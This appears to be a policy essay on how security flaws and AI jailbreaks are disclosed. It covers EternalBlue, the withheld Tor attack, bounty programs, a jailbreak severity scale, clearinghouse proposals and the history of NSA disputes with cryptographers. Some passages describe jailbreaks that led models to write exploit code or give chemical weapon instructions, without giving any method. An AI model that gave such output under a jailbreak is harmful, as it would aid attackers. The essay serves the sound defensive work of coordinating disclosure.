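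University research mostly avoids this process. The 2010 version of the policy exempted flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal funding, and required only notice to the secretariat. This exemption fits Directive 189 well. A flaw that a university delivers under a restricted contract has less protection, because the agency can submit it as its own discovery and argue for keeping it secret.

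EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, shows the risk of keeping a software flaw secret. According to Nakashima and Timberg (2017) in *The Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years, and some officials worried about what would happen if it leaked. After learning that somebody had probably stolen it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

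On May 12, 59 days after the fix, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry worm to more than 200,000 computers. The worm disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts, which canceled over 19,000 appointments by the National Audit Office's estimate. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in the NotPetya attack, which a White House official later estimated caused $10 billion in damage. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of that damage.

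An earlier warning would have given the victims years instead of weeks to protect themselves, and it would have reached them before anybody had a finished tool. This weakens the case for blaming them instead of the NSA, even though most could have installed Microsoft's fix in time and hadn't. The leak also combined the worst features of secrecy and full disclosure, since companies had little time to prepare and criminals got the complete code.

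Adversaries can get a secret tool without stealing it. Symantec, a security company, found that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools from traces of an American attack. An agency that uses an AI attack against a foreign system takes the same risk, and the target may be able to copy the attack after seeing only a few inputs.

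### The canceled Tor talk

Defense funding has also stopped university researchers from explaining an attack. In 2014, Alexander Volynkin and Michael McCord of the Software Engineering Institute planned to tell the Black Hat security conference how to identify users of the Tor network for less than $3,000. The Pentagon funds the institute, which also houses the CERT center. Tor hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through volunteers' computers. Its users include dissidents, journalists and drug dealers.

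In July the conference said it had withdrawn the talk at the request of the institute's lawyers, because the institute hadn't approved the material for public release. Nobody has fully explained why it hadn't. The Pentagon may have objected, or the university may have worried that the researchers had tested their attack on real users without permission.

The Tor Project's security advisory that month showed that someone had attacked real users. The attacker had added computers to the network on January 30 and used them to try to identify people until July 4, when the project removed the computers. The project thought the two researchers were probably responsible. It had spent months asking them for details and received only hints, but these were enough for it to find the attack and release a fix.

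A federal judge confirmed in 2016 that the institute had identified a suspect in a drug case during Defense Department-funded research on Tor. The FBI obtained this information with a subpoena, while the people who could repair Tor had to guess at the method. Part of the institute's purpose was to coordinate the disclosure of flaws that others found, but it failed to do so for this one.

Withdrawing the talk also did little to keep the attack secret, because the conference program had already announced that it was possible and cheap. That announcement was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. If the researchers had privately reported the attack to the Tor Project in January, they would have protected users better and could still have given their talk after the fix.

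### Which lessons fit AI models

The strongest result from software is that a private report with a deadline usually works better than either secrecy or immediate publication. That result depends on being able to repair the flaw. PHP's maintainers could find and replace the faulty code, though even they needed a second attempt. Retraining a model against a jailbreak usually lowers the attack's success rate without removing the cause, so the researcher and the developer can disagree about whether the embargo is over. They could avoid this by agreeing at the start on a date and on a test with new variants of the attack, because a repair that stops only the reported prompt gives little protection.

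In other respects, hosted AI models are easier to protect than ordinary software. When PHP released its fix, attackers could study it and break into servers that hadn't installed it. With a hosted model, the developer installs the repair, so users don't have to, and outsiders can't compare the old parameters with the new ones. Project Zero's extra 30 days for installation would therefore help little with most hosted models, and a paper published just after a successful repair should do less harm than one about a software flaw. Existing copies of an open-weight model are more like the old versions of PHP that nobody repairs.

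Disclosure is harder when several developers share a weakness. PHP had one team of maintainers, and everyone could use its fix. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company has to make its own fix, and they will finish at different times. Publishing when the first company is ready exposes customers of the other four, but waiting for the last lets the slowest company set the publication date. A single deadline for all five is cruder but fairer, and it gives each company a reason to hurry.

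A confidential report is also more likely to leak when more organizations receive it. If each organization had, hypothetically, a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five organizations and 64% with fifty. Researchers could reasonably warn the five developers of the leading hosted models in confidence, but they should assume that a warning sent to every company running an open-weight model is public.

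People also disagree much more about the severity of jailbreaks than about the severity of software flaws. During the PHP leak, one flaw was rumored to score 10, the maximum on the standard severity scale, and its official score was 9.2. The scores were close because the scale has fixed criteria and researchers could demonstrate that a stranger could run programs on the server. A jailbreak produces text, and experts may dispute whether the text would help anyone cause harm. Without an agreed scale, a developer can call a finding trivial and ignore the deadline, while a defense agency can call the same finding serious and keep it secret. Jailbreak researchers also often lack a recognized place to send reports, which software researchers have.

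Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks comparable to the two for software. AI companies that pay outsiders for jailbreaks could easily get a first estimate by counting how many reports describe the same method and how far apart they arrive, as Herr and colleagues did with Android. If rediscovery is common in the first few weeks, researchers should keep embargoes short. If it is rare, even for attacks that take a year of defense funding to find, a sponsor would have a better case for asking researchers to delay publication.

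## How AI researchers report attacks and what they say they want

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can usually work out whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. There are fewer customs for reporting attacks on language models, and the companies that researchers want to warn sometimes have no channel for receiving reports.

### Disclosure in published papers

The best evidence about what academics do comes from *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a 2025 study in which Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of conference papers, for "security" together with terms for adversarial inputs, backdoors and the reconstruction of private data. Sixty of the papers came out between 2019 and 2023, and 20 in 2024.

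For each paper, the team looked for an ethics section, then read the other places where authors usually discuss consequences, then searched the whole text for "ethic". The team also searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company" to find out whether the authors had warned anyone.

Of the 80 papers reviewed, 41 did not discuss ethics. 37% mentioned that somebody might misuse the work. None stated that the authors had told a developer before publishing. If the 80 were a random sample, the true share of papers with such a statement would very probably be below 4%.

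The zero looks worse than it is. Most of the experiments used older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers download and run themselves, so it wasn't obvious whom to warn. The search terms didn't include "jailbreak", and the team left out work without peer review, including the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, who warned four companies. Some authors may also have sent a warning without mentioning it in their papers. The study is good evidence of academic habits up to 2024, but weaker evidence of what people do when they find a jailbreak for a commercial model.

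Of the papers, 36% came without usable code, because the authors offered none, the link was broken or the repository was empty. Lent and colleagues count this as a failure too. They argue that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are busy with other work. Coding agents have weakened that argument by making it so easy for both sides to rebuild attacks.

The team advises researchers to contact the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, it recommends at least trying to alert the developer or the website hosting the model. It admits that this gets harder as experiments cover more models. A program can test an attack on 30 models overnight, but somebody still has to write to each developer and answer its questions.

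Lent and colleagues noticed military and defense-industry institutions among the authors' affiliations, but they didn't examine who paid for the research. Their results therefore can't show whether defense-funded researchers warn developers more or less often than others.

### Two sets of conference rules

Conference rules may explain part of the gap between the two fields. In its 2025 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, expected authors to report a vulnerability to the maker of the affected system in nearly every case, and considered 45 to 90 days before publication a suitable period. Authors had to explain in the submitted paper what they had done or planned to do about the vulnerability, so reviewers could object while there was still time to act.

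NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist. In 2025, they had to state whether they had discussed possible harm to society and described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer no if they gave a reason. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should also guard against security risks their work could create, but the code doesn't set a period for warning a developer.

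The question about safeguarding data and models doesn't fit jailbreaks well, because a jailbreak is a method. A team that publishes a new jailbreak without telling anyone first could answer every question on the NeurIPS checklist honestly and still not meet the security conference's expectations.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programs they have.

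| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks | The same |
| Anthropic | Open program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement and no payment |
| Google | Feedback and legal-complaint forms in its products | No promise of action |
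| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | No stated process |

The confidentiality agreements go well beyond an embargo. Anthropic's bars participants from revealing a jailbreak to anyone else without the company's permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether either agreement allows a researcher to warn a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

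Some secrecy is defensible. One Anthropic bounty asked researchers to attack filters that the company had not yet deployed, and nobody outside needed to know about the filters' weaknesses at that stage. Secrecy about a jailbreak that the company has already fixed is harder to defend.

University researchers who sign such an agreement may also lose the exclusion from export controls for fundamental research. A team with a DARPA grant could have a finding that it can't publish or show to DARPA without the company's consent.

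When a company has no bounty program, a researcher who reports a jailbreak may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear liability, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue them. That is plausible, but having too few staff to handle reports would also explain the lack of a response.

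*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many AI researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, but a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, an app or a direct software connection.

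Anthropic's cyber program is much more permissive than the others. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company opened the program shortly after a jailbreak report led the government to take Anthropic's best model off the market.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

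Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

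The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the order.

In its first statement, Anthropic described Amazon's finding as a narrow technique that got Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

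If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, so its account warrants some caution. But Anthropic named the models it tested, and outsiders with access to Amazon's report could check the comparison.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and customers began to regain access on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test its new safeguards.

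Under the export rules, anyone could probably have posted the same jailbreak online without a license. The government instead restricted the model, a much blunter way to deal with a dangerous finding. The episode gives developers a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly, but also to keep reports away from officials. A researcher who tells a government sponsor before telling the developer now has to consider that the sponsor's colleagues may act on the report before anyone has checked how serious the jailbreak is.

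### Measuring severity

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
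- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Based on Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon finding would get CJS-0 or close to it. The baseline also changes over time. A jailbreak that helped a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects it. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the sum underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

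On the fourth question, a technique scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets full marks once it is public. This is a reasonable measure of present danger. But if developers use it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, publishing a jailbreak makes it look more urgent than reporting it privately. That could reward people for publishing, unless developers also ask how severe a confidential jailbreak would be if it leaked tomorrow.

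The scale covers only cyberattacks, so developers and biologists who disagree about a jailbreak involving pathogens still have no shared measure like it.

### One report for many developers

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, introduced a proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. The specialists called for legal protection for outside researchers and a shared system for reporting flaws. Some of them then built such a system, FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

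FLARE-AI is a free website where people can report an AI flaw by filling in one form, which has six required fields and up to about 30 in total. The first questions are about whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the answers determine which questions come next. The website then produces a report that computers can read, suggests which companies, agencies and databases should get it, and lets the reporter choose among them. This can save a lot of time, since informing a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. At launch, though, only a few organizations received reports directly.

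One of the planned recipients is the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how a report enters VINCE, the center's existing platform for software flaws. Specialists review the report and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with all the affected companies. This could help most with a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

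### What researchers want

Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In autumn 2019 they invited people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them, about 17%, replied. A strong majority agreed that machine learning institutions should review work before publication to assess possible harm.

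That result is weaker support for a military sponsor's veto than it may seem. The question was about review by the institutions that do machine learning research, and a researcher can want to discuss a paper with colleagues without wanting the Pentagon to decide whether it is published. The same respondents had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, and much more in scientific and international organizations. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but were less troubled by work on military logistics.

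Respondents to a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were more favorable. Most of the 160, all AI professionals in the United States, felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. The two results are compatible, since Zhang's sample was international and someone can take a grant from an agency without trusting it to govern the technology. Both surveys are also small and predate ChatGPT, so hardly any of the respondents could have had a jailbreak to report.

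A much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, conducted in late 2023, focused on forecasts and risks. It had 2,778 respondents, all AI researchers, and a response rate of about 15%. Roughly 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. This suggests support for studying dangerous weaknesses, but not for any particular way of publishing them. In all of these surveys, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

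The more recent evidence on reporting comes from Longpre and colleagues, who consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Some security researchers tried an early version of FLARE-AI by using it to report real flaws they had found. People who submit reports wanted short forms and clear information about anonymity and publication, while those who receive them wanted much more detail. The team chose whom to consult, mostly in North America and Europe, so the findings are useful design advice but a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

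### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse between researchers and developers. It would vet people who submit jailbreaks, grade each finding on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish, and would receive credit and a payment funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long its developer took to fix them.

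Until that exists, they want developers to accept reports all year and narrow their confidentiality agreements. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. They could also warn governments and other developers. This is a sensible compromise, but it protects less than it appears to, because researchers could still discuss the ideas behind a jailbreak, which stay useful longer than the exact prompts.

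Google rejects disclosure programs for jailbreaks because it considers the repairs long-term work. The Fable 5 case is some evidence against this, since Anthropic had a filter for the reported technique within weeks. But Anthropic measured its success only on that technique, and customers got more refusals as a result of the filter. Google may be right that the deeper weakness takes longer to repair. Still, a developer can learn from a report it can't fully act on, and other companies may be able to act sooner. Google's objection is a better argument that a fixed 90-day deadline won't always produce a fix than that nobody should take reports.

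It is less clear who should run the clearinghouse. The government already has one for software flaws. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form it in consultation with the National Security Agency and others. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with the Department of War as a partner. Anthropic has promised to take part, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

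Gold Eagle also receives reports through VINCE, and experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the CERT center had enough analysts. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. She also thought the Treasury lacked the trust that researchers had built with the center over decades. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of attracting hackers by not keeping reports centrally, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks has to hold each attack long enough to test it.

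The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* suggests an office inside the Bureau of Industry and Security to receive reports on dangerous AI capabilities. That bureau administers export controls, so after June 2026 a developer might hesitate to tell it anything. Mboizi's (2026) *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* reports that in August, Nvidia and an alliance of companies drafted a framework for sharing findings about AI security incidents. An industry body would probably get more cooperation from developers but would find it harder to publish figures that embarrass its members.

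The CERT center seems the most practical choice because it already coordinates disclosure among competing companies. It would need more money and specialists in biology and chemistry. It would also need to settle its relationship with the Pentagon, which funds its parent institute, to avoid a repeat of the Tor case.

Whether a defense agency should receive the reports depends on what it would do with them. An agency that uses a vulnerable model has the same claim to a warning as a hospital that uses it. It can protect itself if it knows which model is affected, how severe the jailbreak is and when a fix will arrive. It rarely needs the working attack before the developer fixes the model. If it received every attack immediately, it could use some of them against foreign systems, and researchers who distrust the military might stop reporting. The clearinghouse could send defense agencies the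 warning first and give the attack only to staff who test the agency's own systems, under an agreement that forbids any other use.

A sponsor that paid for the research will often have the attack already, but the clearinghouse could still help warn developers. If a university negotiates standing permission to warn them, that permission could also cover reports to the clearinghouse, so that one report reaches every affected company even if the sponsor would rather it didn't.

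## Case history of cryptography and the National Security Agency

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had a near monopoly on cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish work that the agency would have preferred to keep secret. The two sides spent more than twenty years disputing how far the agency could restrict publication. The dispute resumed in late 2026 over weaknesses found with AI models.

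In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if someone hears everything they send each other. The next spring, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, a practical encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Banks could now protect their messages without the government's help, but so could foreign armies, whose messages the NSA would find harder to read.

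### The letter and the secrecy order

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to IEEE, the engineers' society, which was planning a conference at Cornell that October. Without mentioning his employer, he warned that publishing papers on cryptography might count as exporting weapons data, which required a license. The agency denied asking him to write, and Senate investigators later accepted this.

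The letter had no legal force, but MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the matter. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman but were less sure about his students, so he gave their talks at Cornell while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted no one. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptography.

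George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on the invention at the NSA's request. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Davida could have gone to prison for up to two years for describing it. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later treated the order as a mistake.

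Nine years later the Army obtained a similar secrecy order on a method that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already presented at conferences. The Patent Office withdrew the order within days, and the researchers believed that the NSA had intervened on their behalf. The agency may have learned that a late secrecy order mostly attracts attention. The act is still in force, but it operates through patent applications, and researchers have little reason to patent a jailbreak.

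### Leonard Adleman's grant

The NSF paid for much of the early university work on cryptography. In August 1980 it told Adleman that it wouldn't fund the cryptographic parts of his latest proposal, because the NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman hadn't applied to the NSA and didn't want its money. He feared that the NSA might classify his results, or stop paying if he published something it disliked.

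That October, the White House science office brought NSF and NSA together, and they agreed that both could support cryptography. NSF ended up paying for Adleman's work.

Adleman could refuse the NSA's money because he had another possible sponsor. A university that dislikes the terms of AI Forge is in a weaker position, since NSF helps run that program. It can still apply for an ordinary NSF grant, but probably without the computing power and model access the frontier companies supply to AI Forge teams.

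### Voluntary review

Inman wanted a law that would let the NSA review papers on cryptography before publication. To look for a compromise, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from the main mathematical and computing societies and a lawyer from the NSA. In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system with these rules:

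- The NSA would announce which topics it wanted to see.
- An author could send a manuscript to the agency while also sending it to a journal and to colleagues.
- The agency would reply promptly and explain any change it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
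- Neither the author nor the publisher would have to follow the agency's advice.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that even voluntary restraint would damage research in computing and mathematics, and that the public's need for good encryption outweighed the NSA's difficulties.

Researchers did submit papers, and the NSA seems to have rarely asked for changes. Reliable totals of submissions and requested changes are hard to find. They would also be poor evidence of how well the system worked, because they leave out the papers researchers chose not to submit and the topics they avoided.

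The system faded during the 1980s, probably because it had no penalties and didn't bind foreign authors, who were publishing more and more. Another likely reason is that the NSA had a stronger tool in export licensing. Companies needed permission to sell encryption products abroad, so the agency could influence what people used without disputing what academics published.

A 1989 case showed the weakness of voluntary review. Ralph Merkle, one of the students for whom Hellman had spoken at Cornell, had designed two ciphers at Xerox. Xerox showed his paper to the NSA and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But an outside reviewer already had a copy. It reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

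The voluntary system also encouraged officials to seek review of more kinds of research. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that other fields, including computer hardware, lasers and crop forecasts, should accept similar reviews. He warned that Congress might otherwise impose something worse. Later that year the Corson panel proposed a 60-day review of sensitive papers, which President Reagan left out of Directive 189. A sponsor that asks AI researchers to accept voluntary review should expect them to remember how quickly officials tried to extend it to other fields.

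### Source code in court

By the 1990s the dispute had shifted from papers to software. The State Department treated strong encryption programs as munitions, and posting one on the internet could count as exporting it. Three people sued to challenge these rules.

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. Officials told him that he could send the book abroad without a license but needed one for a disk containing the same code. A judge dismissed his lawsuit in 1996. An appeals court sent the case back after the government changed its rules, and did not rule on whether the distinction was constitutional.

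Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a license, so he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, 2–1, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a rule that makes people get permission before they speak). The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case.

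In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. That April a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, ruling for Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 2003 a judge dismissed the remaining claims in a similar suit by Daniel Bernstein, after the government said it didn't intend to enforce the rules against him.

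These cases would help anyone challenging a new law that required a license to publish jailbreak code. But the Supreme Court never heard any of them, and the court in Junger's case recognized that code does things as well as expressing ideas, so the government may regulate it more heavily than an essay. The cases would help much less against a publication veto in a research contract, because the university agreed to the veto.

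### How long the secrets lasted

The public benefited enormously from open publication, because RSA and related systems came to protect most of what people do online. People often tell this history as a victory for openness, but the harm to American intelligence is secret, so nobody outside the government can weigh it against the benefit. The NSA was also mainly trying to restrict ways of making codes, whereas a jailbreak is a way of breaking something, so publishing one protects people less directly than publishing RSA did.

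Two later revelations are more useful for judging secrecy about attacks, because they show how long the agencies were ahead. The first was that Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had invented a version of RSA in 1973, about three and a half years before the MIT team. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997.

The other secret was an attack, differential cryptanalysis, which finds a cipher's key by comparing the encrypted versions of pairs of similar messages. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US government's standard, and the NSA knew of it too. They strengthened the cipher against it and told nobody why. Eli Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990, after roughly sixteen years of secrecy. For most of that time, users of the American standard were protected against an attack that most other designers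 had never heard of. A Japanese cipher called FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

An attack can therefore stay secret for a long time when very few people can find it. AI is making it less likely that so few people can, which is why the events of 2026 matter.

### The weaknesses found by AI

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models in "recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in the code. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported.

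The public first learned from the government that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced this on December 2 and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST had approved the first post-quantum standards in 2024. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also said there was no immediate threat.

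None of them named the weak algorithms, so people looked for clues. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, but suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It didn't say that any of these methods had been broken. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Elliptic curves and RSA are the two main bases of encryption on the web. By December 7, The New York Times had also named elliptic curves as an area of concern.

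If Valsorda guessed correctly, the advice on what to replace revealed part of the secret, much as a software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The vagueness also did harm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, fears that frightened organizations will change their systems too quickly and take important ones offline. He also complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its only statement.

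The secret findings are separate from the research Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the post-quantum standards. Before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who judged them interesting but no threat to systems in use. The company could therefore give early warning of a theoretical result and still publish it in the same season as the secret discoveries.

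### The reported pause

The rest of this account relies mostly on anonymous sources. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had told officials that they hadn't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. A Reuters report from the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter and made the strongest claims.

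| What the press reported | Who said so | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA asked the companies to pause | Unnamed sources in the Times and Reuters reports; Axios cited nobody | The NSA hasn't said whether it asked |
| Anthropic has been on hold since October | One of Reuters' two sources | Anthropic didn't comment |
| Google's work came to a standstill in November | Reuters' sources | Google didn't comment |
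| OpenAI paused | The Information and Reuters' sources | OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which mentions no pause |
| The NSA proposed security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what AI customers can do, and a first look at significant findings | Reuters' sources | The NSA hasn't addressed the proposals |

The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies while advancing research that improves national security. But the agency didn't say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Its denial doesn't rule out such a request, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one kind of research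 and still believe it wasn't slowing technology down.

The request very probably happened. Several news organizations reported it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided to control how such work proceeds. The joint statement also cites a cryptographer's warning against slowing legitimate research, which suggests that someone had proposed doing so. It is less certain that all three companies stopped completely. Axios couldn't establish whether all three had complied, and OpenAI and Anthropic still say they test their models' cryptographic abilities.

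Reuters couldn't determine whether the NSA meant the proposed rules as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government has rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced measures to stop people from using the company's models to find new or better ways to break widely used cryptography. The measures apply even to customers in its program for verified security professionals. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That is a small share, but so few customers are cryptographers that it could still include much of their work.

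### The case for holding back

Nobody can repair a mathematical weakness in an encryption method, so every organization that uses the method has to replace it in browsers, bank terminals, satellites and other systems. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to new methods for exchanging keys, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. If someone published a practical attack before then, criminals could use it against everyone who hadn't switched.

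The risk to old messages strengthens this argument. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect a message that a foreign government recorded in 2024, so publishing the attack could expose that message even after everyone has upgraded. By contrast, publishing a software flaw usually does little further harm once users have installed the fix.

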